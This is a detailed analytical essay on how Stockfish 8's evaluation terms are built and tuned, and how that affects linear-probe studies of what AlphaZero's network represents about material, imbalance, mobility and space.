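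SPSA tunes the sum of such a pair but not how it is split between the two bonuses. When both signs are the same, the two versions differ in $u+v$, so the result carries information about the sum. When the signs are opposite, the versions are identical, but one may still win by luck, and the update then widens or narrows the gap between $u$ and $v$. Over 100,000 games with zamar's final settings and a 60% draw rate, this gap would drift by about 2 centipawns. The drift would be somewhat larger in a real run, which takes larger steps early on. The split therefore stays mostly where the programmers first set it, with some random drift from each tuning run.

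Real features overlap only partly. A rook on an open file can still have few squares to move to if its own pieces block it, so games provide some evidence about the split between the two bonuses. That evidence is weak because shifting a few centipawns from one bonus to the other changes the best move in few positions. VandeVondele's test had a standard error of 1.8 Elo, and reducing that to 0.1 would take almost five million games.

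In the thread about Kiiski's method, another programmer, who posts as bob, warned that tuning several values at once works well only if they don't cancel each other out. The Chess Programming Wiki says that features should be independent for tuning but that this is "not always that simple". Its *Automated Tuning* page quotes the mathematician Ingo Althöfer on his proof that, for any linear evaluation with many terms, some small subset of the terms can do almost as well as the whole, given the right weights. An engine's strength is therefore poor evidence that its division into terms is the correct one.

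Doubling every mobility score doubles both the probe's errors and the spread of the labels, so r² stays the same if the penalty on the weights is adjusted to match. Moving weight between two terms does matter, because each term adds up several features and the move changes the mixture in both. Let $f$ be the feature that the rooks and mobility terms share, $g$ a feature that only the rooks term rewards, and $h$ one that only mobility rewards. Assume that all three are uncorrelated with a standard deviation of 1, and that a network represents $f$ perfectly and the other two not at all.

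| Label | Before the shift | r² | After the shift | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooks | $10g + 10f$ | 0.50 | $10g + 20f$ | 0.80 |
| Mobility | $10h + 20f$ | 0.80 | $10h + 10f$ | 0.50 |
| Sum of the two | $10g + 10h + 30f$ | 0.82 | $10g + 10h + 30f$ | 0.82 |

Before the shift, a researcher would conclude that the network represents mobility better than rooks, and after it the opposite, even though neither the network nor Stockfish's moves have changed. Only the total score avoids this problem, so it is a better-defined label than any of its parts.

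### Why the static score can leave out a capture

The total has a different weakness, because it leaves unfinished exchanges to the quiescence search. Suppose Black's queen has just taken White's, and White can take back. Stockfish 8's static evaluation counts White as a queen down, which in the middlegame is 10.1 pawns on the printed scale. The quiescence search takes the higher of this score and the result of the best capture:

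$$Q(x) = \max\Big(E(x),\ \max_{m}\,\big[-Q(x_m)\big]\Big)$$

Here $E$ is the static evaluation from the point of view of the side to move, and $x_m$ is the position after capture $m$. Recapturing leaves White roughly level, so $Q$ is about 0.

The static score is more often too low than too high, since a player whose queen is under attack can usually move it away. *Quiescence*, a page about the chess program Rival, notes that a score taken when the side to move can win a piece probably underestimates that side's position. The formula corrects this error, because the score after the capture replaces the lower one. A score that is too high would do more damage, because Stockfish's code, as *Quiescent Search* shows, tries no captures when the static evaluation is already high enough to end the line.

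Adding pending recaptures to the static evaluation would make it slower and give the search little that it doesn't already find, so the change would probably fail on Fishtest. Stockfish does have a term for threats, but its bonuses are far smaller than the value of the threatened piece.

McGrath and colleagues point out that AlphaZero's search, unlike Stockfish's, can stop a line halfway through an exchange and use the network's value for that position. The network therefore has to look ahead a little by itself. Other probes in their study suggest that it does, since they predicted with high accuracy whether a side can capture the opposing queen and whether that side is threatened with checkmate. In the middle of a queen exchange, a good AlphaZero network and a good Stockfish evaluation should return quite different numbers.

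### Predicting the total score

Even so, probes predicted Stockfish's phased total well. For probes placed after ten blocks, r² was very low early in training, began to rise substantially only after 16,000 steps, was above 0.75 from 64,000 steps on and levelled off at about 128,000. McGrath and colleagues found this accuracy surprising for such a complex score, and saw the same rise across many other labels. AlphaZero's choice of moves also changed rapidly in this period.

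If the total varies by 3 pawns from position to position, an r² of 0.75 means the probe is typically off by 1.5 pawns. That is accurate enough to tell who is winning in a lopsided position, but too coarse for the judgements strong players care about, where the difference is often a few tenths of a pawn.

Material probably accounts for much of the score. A queen is worth about 10 pawns, while mobility in Ferdy's position came to less than a third of a pawn. A probe could therefore explain most of the variance in the total from material alone and capture almost none of the other terms. The result doesn't show that AlphaZero represents each of Stockfish's terms or weighs the smaller ones similarly.

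### Twelve positions with a queen to take

McGrath and colleagues then examined the 0.05% of test positions where the probe for the total score at block 10 of the fully trained network had the largest squared error. In 12 of these positions the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen, often without giving up anything. They suggest that the probe detected this capture. They describe such errors as a "difference of opinion" between the engines that is greatest halfway through an exchange of queens.

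With 30,000 test positions, the largest 0.05% of errors number 15, so about three must have gone the other way. This split is odd if "White" means the player with the white pieces, because White's queen should be hanging as often as Black's. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The split makes more sense if "White" means the side to move, which it may, since AlphaZero turns the board around when Black is to move. The static score would then be too low mainly for the side that can capture, which would put most of the large errors on one side.

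A more mundane explanation, though, is that any imperfect probe tends to pull extreme scores towards the average. Positions where one side is a queen down are extreme, and they seldom last in human games because the player usually recaptures at once or resigns. So a list of the most extreme scores would contain many positions with a queen to recapture, even if the network did not represent the possible recapture.

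The size of the errors helps distinguish the two explanations. With an r² of 0.75, and if scores and predictions are roughly normally distributed, a probe would on average predict −7.5 for a position that Stockfish scores at −10, an error of 2.5 pawns. If the network fully accounted for the recapture, the probe would predict a score near 0, an error of about 10. If the total has a standard deviation of 3 pawns, even normally distributed errors would exceed 5 pawns in the worst 0.05% of positions. Shrinkage alone therefore seems too weak to explain the 12.

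The probe's training also favours the paper's explanation. The probe is trained to reproduce Stockfish's score, which doesn't include the possible capture. If the activations held the current material and the capture as two separate numbers, the probe could use the first and leave out the second. Large errors in exactly these positions suggest that by block 10 the network has partly combined the two into something like the material that will remain after the exchange. That number would be more useful for predicting the result of the game, but it would make the sparse probe worse at predicting a static score.

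But the network's input includes the seven previous positions, and White still had a queen in most of them. If some of that history survives in the activations, the probe could overestimate White's material without any look-ahead. The outliers also clustered when McGrath and colleagues mapped the activations with t-SNE, a method that places similar activations close together, but this doesn't establish look-ahead either. Positions in the middle of a queen exchange would produce similar activations for many reasons, including the missing queen and the identical last move.

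A fairer comparison would use pairs of positions that Stockfish scores equally, with White a queen down in both but able to recapture in only one. If the probe predicted about 0 when White can recapture and −10 when it can't, the network would be taking the recapture into account. Giving the network the same board with a different history would show whether the earlier positions affect the prediction.

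McGrath and colleagues got this result with the first combination of label and cutoff they tried, so they did not choose either to make it striking. But they call the case exceptional and say that many other errors probably come from failures of the probe. A few such errors also account for little of the probe's total error. Fifteen errors of 10 pawns each, spread over 30,000 positions, add only 0.05 to the average squared error. With a standard deviation of 3 pawns, the variance is 9, so removing them would raise r² by less than 0.01.

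Smaller exchanges could matter more because they are so common. Every trade of knights or bishops passes through a position where one side is temporarily a piece behind, and a random sample from human games will include some of these positions. Suppose a recapture worth 3 pawns was pending in 10% of the test positions, and the network accounted for every one. This alone would lower the probe's r² by 0.1, even with no gap in what AlphaZero had learned about chess. Filtering out such positions, or scoring them with the quiescence search, would show how much of the missing 0.25 they explain.

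### Explaining AlphaZero's value with six terms

A good prediction of Stockfish's total still leaves open how much AlphaZero's own judgement depends on material, king safety or anything else. To study that, McGrath and colleagues reversed the direction. They took Stockfish's scores as inputs and tried to predict the network's value output, its estimate of the game's result:

$$\hat v = \tanh\big(w^{\top}c + b\big)$$

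The vector $c$ holds the scores for a position, $w$ holds their weights, and tanh maps the weighted sum to the range from −1 to 1. The weights were fitted on 100,000 positions by minimising the average absolute error, and were refitted for each checkpoint.

The first test used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights had moved close to the values that beginners learn. This is reassuring about the method, because piece counts mean the same thing in any engine.

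They then used six of Stockfish's phased totals: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. They divided each by its standard deviation, so that its weight gives the effect of a typical change in the term rather than a change of one centipawn. Material began to count first, at around 16,000 steps. King safety, mobility and threats followed from about 32,000. Space began to count late, and its weight stayed comparatively small. Imbalance had a small negative weight and contributed almost nothing.

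It would be easy to conclude that AlphaZero slightly dislikes what Stockfish's imbalance term rewards. But the weight measures what imbalance adds once the other five terms are known, and imbalance and material both depend on the pieces left on the board. With two standardised inputs and an ordinary linear regression, the second weight is

$$w_2 = \frac{r_2 - \rho\,r_1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the correlations of the inputs with the value output and $\rho$ is their correlation with each other. Suppose that material has a correlation of 0.7 with AlphaZero's value, imbalance has 0.35, and the two have 0.6 with each other. The weight for material is then 0.77 and the weight for imbalance is −0.11. In this example, AlphaZero does prefer positions with a better imbalance score, and the weight comes out negative anyway. More data would not change it, since the formula contains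 no sampling error.

The same applies to the low weight for space. A side with more space often has more mobile pieces, so the regression may have given mobility credit that belongs to both. The regression's six terms also leave out Stockfish's scores for rooks, pawns and passed pawns. If AlphaZero values what those scores measure, the regression assigns part of that value to the included terms that correlate with them.

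Stockfish's tuning makes comparisons between the weights even less reliable. In the earlier example, shifting some weight from mobility to rooks left the engine's play unchanged. Suppose AlphaZero's value depends only on the shared feature $f$. If mobility is the only input and both sides of the regression are standardised, mobility's regression weight would be 0.89 before the shift and 0.71 after it. Standardising doesn't prevent this, because the shift changes what the mobility score is made of as well as its size. A researcher would wrongly infer that mobility matters less to AlphaZero's value, when the only change was in how Stockfish divides the score between mobility and rooks.

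Comparing weights across checkpoints is safer, because the six scores for a position stay the same, so any change in the weights must come from AlphaZero. Some of that change may reflect growing confidence. An untrained network has little basis for telling winning positions from losing ones. As its values spread out towards −1 and 1 during training, all the weights can grow together, so the order in which they rise is more informative than the fact that they rise.

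Evidence that doesn't involve Stockfish supports that order. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, reviewed 100 games from each of several matches between checkpoints before he saw any numerical results. He thought the version from 16,000 steps had only a crude understanding of material, while the one from 32,000 had a solid grasp of it. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, the main improvement he noticed was in king safety.

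## Material and piece imbalance

Stockfish 8 splits the evaluation of material into two terms, material and imbalance, and neither is a sum of fixed piece values. Beginners learn such a sum, in which a pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Chessprogramming wiki's *Material* describes the usual engine version similarly, as a constant value for each piece on the board.

### Piece values and piece-square tables

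Stockfish 8 gives each type of piece a middlegame and an endgame value. The last two columns show these values as the engine prints them, in units of a pawn's endgame value.

| Piece | Middlegame value | Endgame value | Middlegame, printed | Endgame, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 188 | 248 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Knight | 753 | 832 | 3.04 | 3.35 |
| Bishop | 826 | 897 | 3.33 | 3.62 |
| Rook | 1,285 | 1,371 | 5.18 | 5.53 |
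| Queen | 2,513 | 2,650 | 10.13 | 10.69 |

The values rise towards the endgame, by 32% for a pawn but only 5% for a queen. If a side stays exactly one pawn ahead while the other pieces are traded, its phased material score therefore grows by about a third.

The material term also includes piece-square tables, which give each type of piece a bonus or penalty for the square it stands on. Stockfish doesn't keep these separate from the piece values. In a 2022 copy of the code, Stockfish builds a single table at start-up by adding the value of each piece to its bonus for each square, then mirrors the table and reverses its signs for Black. The "material" line in the engine's printout is the sum of these entries:

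$$\text{material} = \sum_{\text{White}} \big(v_p + b_p(s)\big) - \sum_{\text{Black}} \big(v_p + b_p(s)\big)$$

Here $v_p$ is the value of piece $p$ and $b_p(s)$ its bonus on square $s$, seen from its owner's side of the board. Stockfish 8 also includes square bonuses in its material score. Moving a knight from b1 to c3 on the first move raises White's middlegame material by about 0.4 on the printed scale, even without a capture. The king has a table too, so castling also changes the material score.

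McGrath and colleagues mention that Stockfish's material score includes "position-specific evaluation terms" and is not a simple combination of piece counts. These terms are bonuses for the squares the pieces stand on, and they are a small correction when one side is a rook ahead. But they are the whole score when both sides have the same pieces, as they do through most openings, so a probe trained only on such positions would learn piece placement.

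### The imbalance polynomial

The imbalance term adjusts each piece's value according to which other pieces are on the board. For example, two bishops are worth more than twice as much as one, because together they cover squares of both colours. The forum thread *Stockfish* reproduces the code from version 1.7.1, where a comment credits the second-degree polynomial formula to Tord Romstad, one of the engine's original programmers. That version also had separate penalties for redundant rooks and queens, based on a paper by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman.

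The polynomial works on six counts for each side: bishop pair, pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The bishop pair is treated as an extra type of piece, with a count of 1 for a side that has at least two bishops and 0 otherwise. If $w$ and $b$ are the counts for White and Black, the score is

$$I = \frac{S(w,b) - S(b,w)}{16}, \qquad S(x,y) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} x_i\,\big(O_{ij}\,x_j + T_{ij}\,y_j\big)$$

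The table $O$ holds a coefficient for each pair of a side's own pieces, and $T$ holds one for each pairing of its pieces with the opponent's. Both tables are triangular rather than full 6-by-6 squares, as the forum post *Value of pieces* points out.

The coefficients differ between versions. A 2020 variant of Stockfish has one number per pair, as Stockfish 8 did, while the 2022 copy has separate middlegame and endgame numbers. The example below uses the 2022 middlegame numbers, so it shows how the calculation works but not the exact score Stockfish 8 would give. White has a king, two bishops and six pawns, and Black has a king, a bishop, a knight and six pawns.

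| Own pieces | Coefficient | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop pair | 1,419 | 1,419 | 0 |
| Bishop pair with pawns | 101 | 606 | 0 |
| Bishops with pawns | 118 | 1,416 | 708 |
| Knight with pawns | 249 | 0 | 1,494 |
| Knight with itself | −49 | 0 | −49 |
| Bishop with knight | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum | | 3,441 | 2,163 |

Pairs of pawns add the same amount to both sides, so they cancel. White leads by 1,278, or 80 internal units after division by 16. The table for opposing pieces favours Black in this case and cuts White's lead to about 50 units, roughly 0.4 of a middlegame pawn in that version.

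The lead would be about 91 units with no pawns on the board and about 36 with eight on each side, because the knight gains more from pawns than the bishops do. An even trade of pawns therefore changes the imbalance score without changing who is ahead in material.

Stockfish's imbalance score is zero whenever both sides have exactly the same pieces. Chess players use "imbalance" for unlike pieces of similar value, such as a rook and pawn against a bishop and knight, and would call an extra pawn a lead. Stockfish's polynomial scores an extra pawn too. For example, if White has two knights, the knight–pawn coefficient alone adds 31 units for the extra pawn.

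As with the rooks and mobility terms, weight can shift between the material and imbalance terms, and programmers have changed both together. In a note in NCM's *Dev Builds » 20180814-0636* (2018), Alain Savard describes his change as a follow-up to one that had altered some piece values and some of the polynomial's coefficients.

### Three labels for material

Besides Stockfish's scores, McGrath and colleagues programmed two simpler labels. One is the beginner's 1-3-3-5-9 sum of piece values, which they also call "material", and the other is the number of pieces. Each is computed for the side to move, for its opponent, and as the difference between them. The table shows how much each difference would change after three events in White's favour and after a knight move that only improves the piece's position. It includes square bonuses only for the knight move.

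| Event | Stockfish material, middlegame | 1-3-3-5-9 sum | Number of pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| White moves a knight from b1 to c3 | about +0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| White trades a knight for a bishop | +0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| White trades a knight for a rook | +2.15 | +2 | 0 |
| White wins a queen for nothing | +10.13 | +9 | +1 |

The 1-3-3-5-9 sum is close to what most players mean by material. Stockfish's score is consistent with it for large advantages but also varies when both sides have the same sum. The number of pieces is a poor substitute for either, since a queen and a knight count the same.

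### What the probes could read

McGrath and colleagues report that probes could predict the simpler material label for either side at every stage of training and from every layer, including the raw input. The difference between the sides became predictable only after training, and more so in deeper layers. (They describe this label as measuring "only piece count", which could mean either of their own labels, though "material evaluation", their other name for it, fits the 1-3-3-5-9 sum better.)

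This seems odd at first, because one side's material total and the difference between the two sides are both weighted sums of the input. A probe could compute one side's total exactly by giving every square on that side's pawn grid a weight of 1, every square on its knight grid a weight of 3, and so on. It could compute the difference by also giving the other side's grids the same weights with minus signs.

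The likely reason is the L1 penalty. Pawns can stand on 48 squares and other pieces on 64, so the weights for one side add up to 48 + 64 × 20 = 1,328. With the smallest $\lambda$ in the study, 0.003, the penalty is 4.0. A side starts with 39 points and loses most of them in a long game, so its total varies a lot. If the standard deviation is 9 points, the variance is 81, and a penalty of 4.0 still allows an r² of at least 0.95.

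The difference needs twice as many weights, for a penalty of 8.0, but varies much less. With a standard deviation of 2 points, guessing the mean gives a squared error of only 4. The exact solution therefore scores worse on the probe's own objective than using no weights at all, so the fitting procedure produces a less accurate solution with a smaller penalty. These figures assume that the researchers fitted the labels in points, without rescaling them.

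McGrath and colleagues similarly explain the rise in later layers by suggesting that the trained network encodes the difference compactly, so the probe no longer has to compute it from piece locations.

### Which plot shows which label

The 2021 preprint reports a different pattern for Stockfish's own scores. In well-trained networks, r² for material and imbalance peaks in an early layer and then drops "dramatically". But the descriptions of the plots are inconsistent, which affects how strong the evidence for each drop is.

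The preprint captions one plot "Stockfish material score", but its text describes the plot as "piece count difference" and gives the code name `material_t_mg`. In the appendix's naming scheme, that code means the middlegame value of Stockfish's material term, taken as the difference between the sides, so the caption is right and the plot does not show a piece count. The study otherwise concentrates on phased values, such as the imbalance score in the neighbouring plot, `imbalance_t_ph`.

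In the PNAS version, the captions describe two plots as Stockfish's "material score". The one whose caption mentions a decline in later layers almost certainly shows imbalance, because the preprint's caption for imbalance mentions the same decline, and McGrath and colleagues refer to this figure in PNAS when they discuss where the network holds information about imbalance.

The drop for imbalance is well supported, since both versions describe it and the PNAS text adds that probes could not predict the score from the last block at all. Its timing is less clear, because the preprint's caption places the decline after 100,000 training steps, but a later passage describes it as present throughout training. For material, the main evidence for the drop is the sentence in the preprint that also misnames the label.

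### Why the scores might fall in later layers

McGrath and colleagues suggest that probe accuracy drops because the network either uses the information and then discards it, or encodes it in a form a linear probe can't read. For imbalance, they also see the drop as evidence that AlphaZero evaluates material differently from Stockfish. Another explanation is that the network could keep the ordinary idea of material and lose only what Stockfish's labels add to it.

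The simpler material label rules out one version of the first explanation, that the network loses information about which side has more material, because the difference between the sides becomes easier to decode in deeper layers. Later layers must instead lose something that Stockfish's score contains and the simpler label does not, such as the square bonuses or the exact piece values.

This loss should be limited. Suppose the simple difference accounts for 90% of the variance in Stockfish's material score, and probes in a late layer predict that difference with an r² of 0.9. If the remaining 10% is unrelated to the probe's predictions, the same layer should give an r² of at least 0.81 for Stockfish's score. A much larger fall would mean that the square bonuses account for more than 10% of the variance, or that late layers encode the simple difference less well than the paper's description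 suggests. Anyone with the labels could check the first explanation without a neural network, by predicting Stockfish's material score from piece counts and measuring the unexplained variance.

Imbalance is harder to interpret. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan's *Game Changer* (2019), a study of AlphaZero's games, suggests that the program judges imbalance differently. A difference in judgement could explain a low r², but not, by itself, why r² is higher in early layers than in late ones. Piece counts may be easy to read from early layers, and a weighted sum of those counts can approximate Stockfish's polynomial.

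One of the larger coefficients in Stockfish's imbalance term multiplies the product of a side's knight and pawn counts. If these counts are independent, with means of 1.2 knights and 6 pawns and standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.5, a weighted sum of them explains 95% of the variance in their product. The share may be lower for the difference between the sides, because their piece counts tend to be similar. Still, a high r² in an early layer doesn't require AlphaZero to have computed anything like Stockfish's imbalance.

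Later layers might then replace the counts with AlphaZero's own evaluation of the pieces, or with a broader estimate of who is winning. Either would lower r² for imbalance, so the drop doesn't show whether AlphaZero evaluates the pieces differently from Stockfish or has already used the information and discarded it. Both explanations are compatible with the finding that imbalance adds almost nothing when Stockfish's terms are used to predict AlphaZero's value output.

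Some of the information probably remains. The policy output has to give probability to legal moves, so the last block needs to retain much of the information about where the pieces are. McGrath and colleagues make this point and show an activation that responds to opposing central pawns in all 20 blocks. If most piece locations survive, a sufficiently flexible probe could count the pieces and calculate Stockfish's polynomial from them. The drop would then mean that the score has become harder for a sparse linear probe to extract. The encoding may have become non-linear, or it may still be linear but spread over so many activations that the L1 penalty prevents the probe from reading it well. Refitting the probe with a weaker penalty would help separate these two cases.

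The decline during training affects only imbalance, and only in later layers. *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, a press article by Doggers, simplifies this, saying that AlphaZero at first follows Stockfish's evaluation of material more and more closely, then diverges from it. A more direct test of whether AlphaZero stops representing such features would use the yes-or-no label for the bishop pair, which contains none of Stockfish's coefficients. If that label stayed readable in the last block while imbalance did not, the network would have kept the feature and dropped only Stockfish's weighting of it.

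## Mobility, piece placement and space

Shannon measured mobility by counting legal moves. Stockfish counts squares for each piece, but leaves out some the piece can reach and includes others it can't. It then looks up the bonus for that count in a table, with different bonuses for each type of piece.

### Which squares count

Engine programmers measure mobility in different ways. A post in the forum thread *Most common/top evaluation features?* suggests counting the squares a piece can legally reach, the squares it could reach if its own king's safety didn't matter, or only the squares that no enemy pawn or less valuable enemy piece attacks. The post also notes that programmers often accept a less accurate count to save time, because the engine needs the count at every position in its quiescence search. In reply, Daniel Anulliero says that the engine ISA counts mobility only for knights.

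Stockfish counts the squares that each knight, bishop, rook and queen attacks. In the 2022 copy of the code, it leaves out squares that

- an enemy pawn attacks,
- the side's own king or queen occupies,
- one of its own pawns occupies, if that pawn is blocked or still on the second or third rank,
- one of its own pieces occupies while shielding the king from attack.

Squares occupied by the side's other pieces count, so a rook gains mobility by defending its own bishop. Stockfish 8 computes its label similarly, but with different constants and slightly different exclusions.

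If moving a piece would expose its own king, only the squares on the line through the king and that piece count toward its mobility. A pinned knight has no such squares because it has no legal moves.

When Stockfish measures mobility, it extends a bishop's attacks through queens, and a rook's attacks through queens and friendly rooks. The back rook of a pair on an open file therefore gets credit for squares beyond the front rook, which it can't reach in one move. Code posted in the thread *What is the current consensus on mobility evaluation?* similarly extends rook attacks through friendly rooks and bishop attacks through friendly bishops.

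### A knight and a rook in the table

The knight and rook bonuses below are from the 2022 version and use its internal units, in which a pawn is worth 126 in the middlegame and 208 in the endgame.

| Squares counted | Knight, middlegame | Knight, endgame | Rook, middlegame | Rook, endgame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −62 | −79 | −60 | −82 |
| 1 | −53 | −57 | −24 | −15 |
| 2 | −12 | −31 | 0 | 17 |
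| 3 | −3 | −17 | 3 | 43 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 72 |
| 5 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 100 |
| 6 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 102 |
| 7 | 28 | 21 | 30 | 122 |
| 8 | 37 | 26 | 41 | 133 |
| 12 | | | 57 | 165 |
| 14 | | | 67 | 175 |

After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6, White's knight on f3 attacks eight squares. The mobility count excludes d2 and h2, which hold White's unmoved pawns, e1, which holds White's king, and d4, which Black's e5 pawn attacks. The remaining four squares, e5, g1, g5 and h4, give the knight a mobility bonus of 3 units in the middlegame and 7 in the endgame.

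The knight has five legal moves: d4, e5, g5, h4 and g1. Stockfish excludes d4 because a pawn guards it and counts the other four, but a chess player would not call all four good. Black's queen can take the knight for nothing on g5 or h4. On e5 the knight wins a pawn, but Black's knight on c6 then captures it. The only safe move is back to g1, where the knight came from.

Suppose White has a king on g1, pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and rooks on d1 and d2. The d-file is otherwise empty, and no black pawn attacks it. The rook on d1 has five legal moves, to a1, b1, c1, e1 and f1. Stockfish also counts the seven squares from d2 to d8, for a total of twelve, and awards 57 units in the middlegame and 165 in the endgame. Counting only the five legal moves would give 14 and 100. Stockfish's count may be closer here to what players mean by mobility, since they regard doubled rooks on an open file as active.

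### What an extra square is worth

A count of legal moves treats a queen move and a knight move alike. Stockfish does not, as the average gain per extra square in the 2022 tables shows:

| Piece | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 12 | 13 |
| Bishop | 11 | 12 |
| Rook | 9 | 18 |
| Queen | 5 | 10 |

An extra square is worth less for a rook than for a knight in the middlegame, and more in the endgame. Stockfish 6 had different tables, but similar weights could explain why mobility in Ferdy's position favoured Black in the middlegame score and White in the endgame score, if White's rooks had more squares than Black's and Black's bishops and knight had more than White's minor pieces. Black also had an extra bishop, and Stockfish adds up the bonuses without correcting for the number of pieces. In the 2022 copy, a bishop with five squares adds 53 units to the middlegame score.

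The relative weights come from tuning. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20151222-1002* records a change by Alain Savard in December 2015, before Stockfish 8. Until then, every piece had used the same scaling factors, 266 for the middlegame and 334 for the endgame. Savard's tuning changed these to 298 and 353 for rooks and 249 and 328 for bishops, plus small adjustments. For the same square counts, this made a rook's middlegame mobility about 20% more valuable relative to a bishop's.

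### Mobility as a target for a probe

McGrath and colleagues found signs that AlphaZero counts possible moves. They used non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate the activations at each square as a weighted sum of 36 recurring patterns per block. One pattern in the third block appears to count how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square. They caution that such interpretations remain tentative until someone tests them quantitatively.

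If that reading is right, a linear probe could approximate the opponent's total number of moves by summing the pattern over the board. That total wouldn't predict Stockfish's mobility perfectly, because it doesn't show which pieces the moves belong to. Suppose the number of squares varies independently for each type of piece, with a standard deviation of 2 for knights, 3 for bishops, 3 for rooks and 5 for queens. With the average middlegame weights above, the total would give an r² of about 0.90. A network that kept a separate count for each type of piece would avoid this loss.

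The mobility bonuses in the tables are not linear in the count, which also lowers r², though not by much. If a network represented a knight's mobility count exactly and all counts from 0 to 8 were equally common, a straight line would explain 91% of the variance in the knight's middlegame bonus. For a rook's endgame bonus the figure is 88%. Almost all the loss for knights comes from counts of 0 and 1. From 2 to 8 the bonus is nearly linear, and r² would be above 0.99.

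The exclusions are harder for a linear probe. A square counts only if a piece attacks it and no enemy pawn does, and the probe can't multiply these two yes-or-no facts itself. The exclusions therefore lower r² wherever the network represents attacked squares without taking pawns into account. This may be less of a problem in later blocks, because AlphaZero has to choose good moves, and putting a knight where a pawn can take it is usually a bad one. McGrath and colleagues show another pattern that seems to mark better moves more strongly, including the capture of an undefended queen. But a network that had learned to discount every losing move would also discount g5 and h4 in the knight example, and so would undercount relative to Stockfish's label.

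A probe can reach a higher r² on one-sided mobility labels just by counting pieces, which it can do from the raw input. A side with two rooks and two bishops usually has a higher mobility score than a side with one of each. Subtracting Black's score from White's removes this effect when both sides have the same pieces, but not when one side is ahead in material.

### The knight, bishop, rook and queen terms

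Stockfish has four further terms named after pieces. They add bonuses and penalties for particular features of a piece's position, but exclude its basic value, square bonus and mobility bonus. The 'knights' label therefore isn't an overall judgement of a side's knights. *Chess*, a university teaching page (Cafiero, 2026), reproduces the middlegame formula from a later version of Stockfish, which adds piece values, square bonuses, piece features and mobility separately.

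The knights term rewards outposts, advanced squares from which enemy pawns can't drive a knight away. Players define outposts differently. According to a post in the forum thread *Outpost evaluation*, the chess writer Aron Nimzowitsch required that a pawn defend the square and that the square be on a half-open file, where the knight's side has no pawn. The poster knew of no program that required a half-open file.

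Nimzowitsch's definition is also looser because it can include squares that an enemy pawn could attack. In the post's example, White has a knight on d5 and pawns on c2 and e4, and Black has pawns on c7, d6 and e5. Black can attack the knight by playing the c-pawn to c6, but this leaves the d6 pawn without a defender. Nimzowitsch still called d5 an outpost. Stockfish gives no outpost bonus because the c-pawn can attack the square. A network that had learned Nimzowitsch's definition would have a lower r² against Stockfish's labels on such positions.

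The same thread includes a reason to keep the feature anyway. Ed Schröder's notes on his own engine show a result of 46.0% with a similar bonus set to zero. If that is a match score against the normal version, the bonus was worth about 28 Elo.

The bishops term penalises a side for having pawns on the same colour of square as its bishop, since they get in the bishop's way. McGrath and colleagues also programmed this feature as a count, for sides with a single bishop, and found that even the best probes predicted it poorly. They suspect that the sparsity penalty hurts labels involving pawns more than others, because there are usually more pawns than other pieces. The count is also difficult to predict because a pawn on a light square adds to it only if the bishop moves on light squares, so the probe needs the network to have combined these two facts already. A good r² for the bishops term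 as a whole could therefore come mostly from other things, such as how many bishops and pawns a side has.

The rooks term overlaps most with mobility. It rewards a rook on a file with no pawns, or with no pawns of its own side, where the rook usually also has more squares available. Cafiero gives a rook on an open file as an example of mobility. The term also penalises a rook shut in beside its own king, but only if the rook's mobility count is three squares or fewer. A probe for the rooks term can therefore score above zero on a network that represents mobility but not files.

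The queens term mainly penalises a queen when only one piece stands between it and an enemy bishop or rook. If that piece is the same colour as the queen, moving it exposes the queen to attack (a relative pin). If it belongs to the opponent, they can attack the queen by moving it. In most other positions the term is at or near zero, so the label is nearly binary, even though it is measured in centipawns. A low r² would therefore be weak evidence about whether AlphaZero can distinguish a well-placed queen from a badly placed one.

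### Space

Players say a side has more space when its pawns have advanced and its pieces have more room behind them. Stockfish's space term counts only squares on files c to f, on the second, third and fourth ranks from that side's point of view. Advancing the a- and b-pawns therefore adds nothing to White's count, although a player would say it gains space on the queenside. It can only lower Black's count, if the b-pawn gets far enough to attack a c-file square counted for Black.

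In the 2022 copy, a square in this area is safe if it holds none of the side's own pawns and no enemy pawn attacks it. It counts twice if it is also within three squares behind one of the side's pawns and no enemy piece attacks it. If $b$ is the resulting count, $n$ the number of pieces the side has, including pawns and the king, and $k$ the number of blocked pawns on the board, up to nine, the score is

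$$\text{space} = \left\lfloor \frac{b\,(n-3+k)^2}{16} \right\rfloor$$

The space term applies only to the middlegame value. Squaring the second factor makes space more valuable when there are many pieces to fit into it, which roughly matches what players believe.

Suppose White has pawns on d4 and e4, Black has pawns on d6 and e6, all other pawns are on their starting squares, and no pieces have been captured. White has eight safe squares, and the four behind the advanced pawns count twice, for a total of 12. White's pawns attack four of the squares on Black's side, leaving Black with four safe squares. Two of these count twice, for a total of 6. No pawns are blocked, so White scores 126 units and Black scores 63.

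Stockfish sets space to zero if the sum of piece values that determines the phase is below a threshold, which is 11,551 in the 2022 copy and 12,222 in the 2020 variant. With the 2022 piece values, the sum for a full board is 16,604. Exchanging queens lowers it to 11,528, which is 23 below the 2022 threshold. The next table shows how the label changes when the queens are exchanged and all the pawns remain.

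| White minus Black | Queens on | Queens off, if there were no threshold | Queens off, with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlegame value | 63 | 54 | 0 |
| Phased value | 63 | 36 | 0 |

The drop from 63 to 36 has some basis in chess, since players advise the side with less space to exchange pieces. The rest comes from the threshold. White still has the same central pawns, and most players would still say White has more space. With Stockfish 8's piece values, a full board without queens adds up to 11,456, so either threshold would switch the term off there too.

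This lowers r² for the difference between the sides. If phases are spread evenly, the blend of middlegame and endgame values already limits a probe's r² to 0.75, even if the network represents the middlegame difference exactly. The threshold sets the label to zero whenever the phase is below about 0.67, which lowers the limit to 0.32 under the same assumptions.

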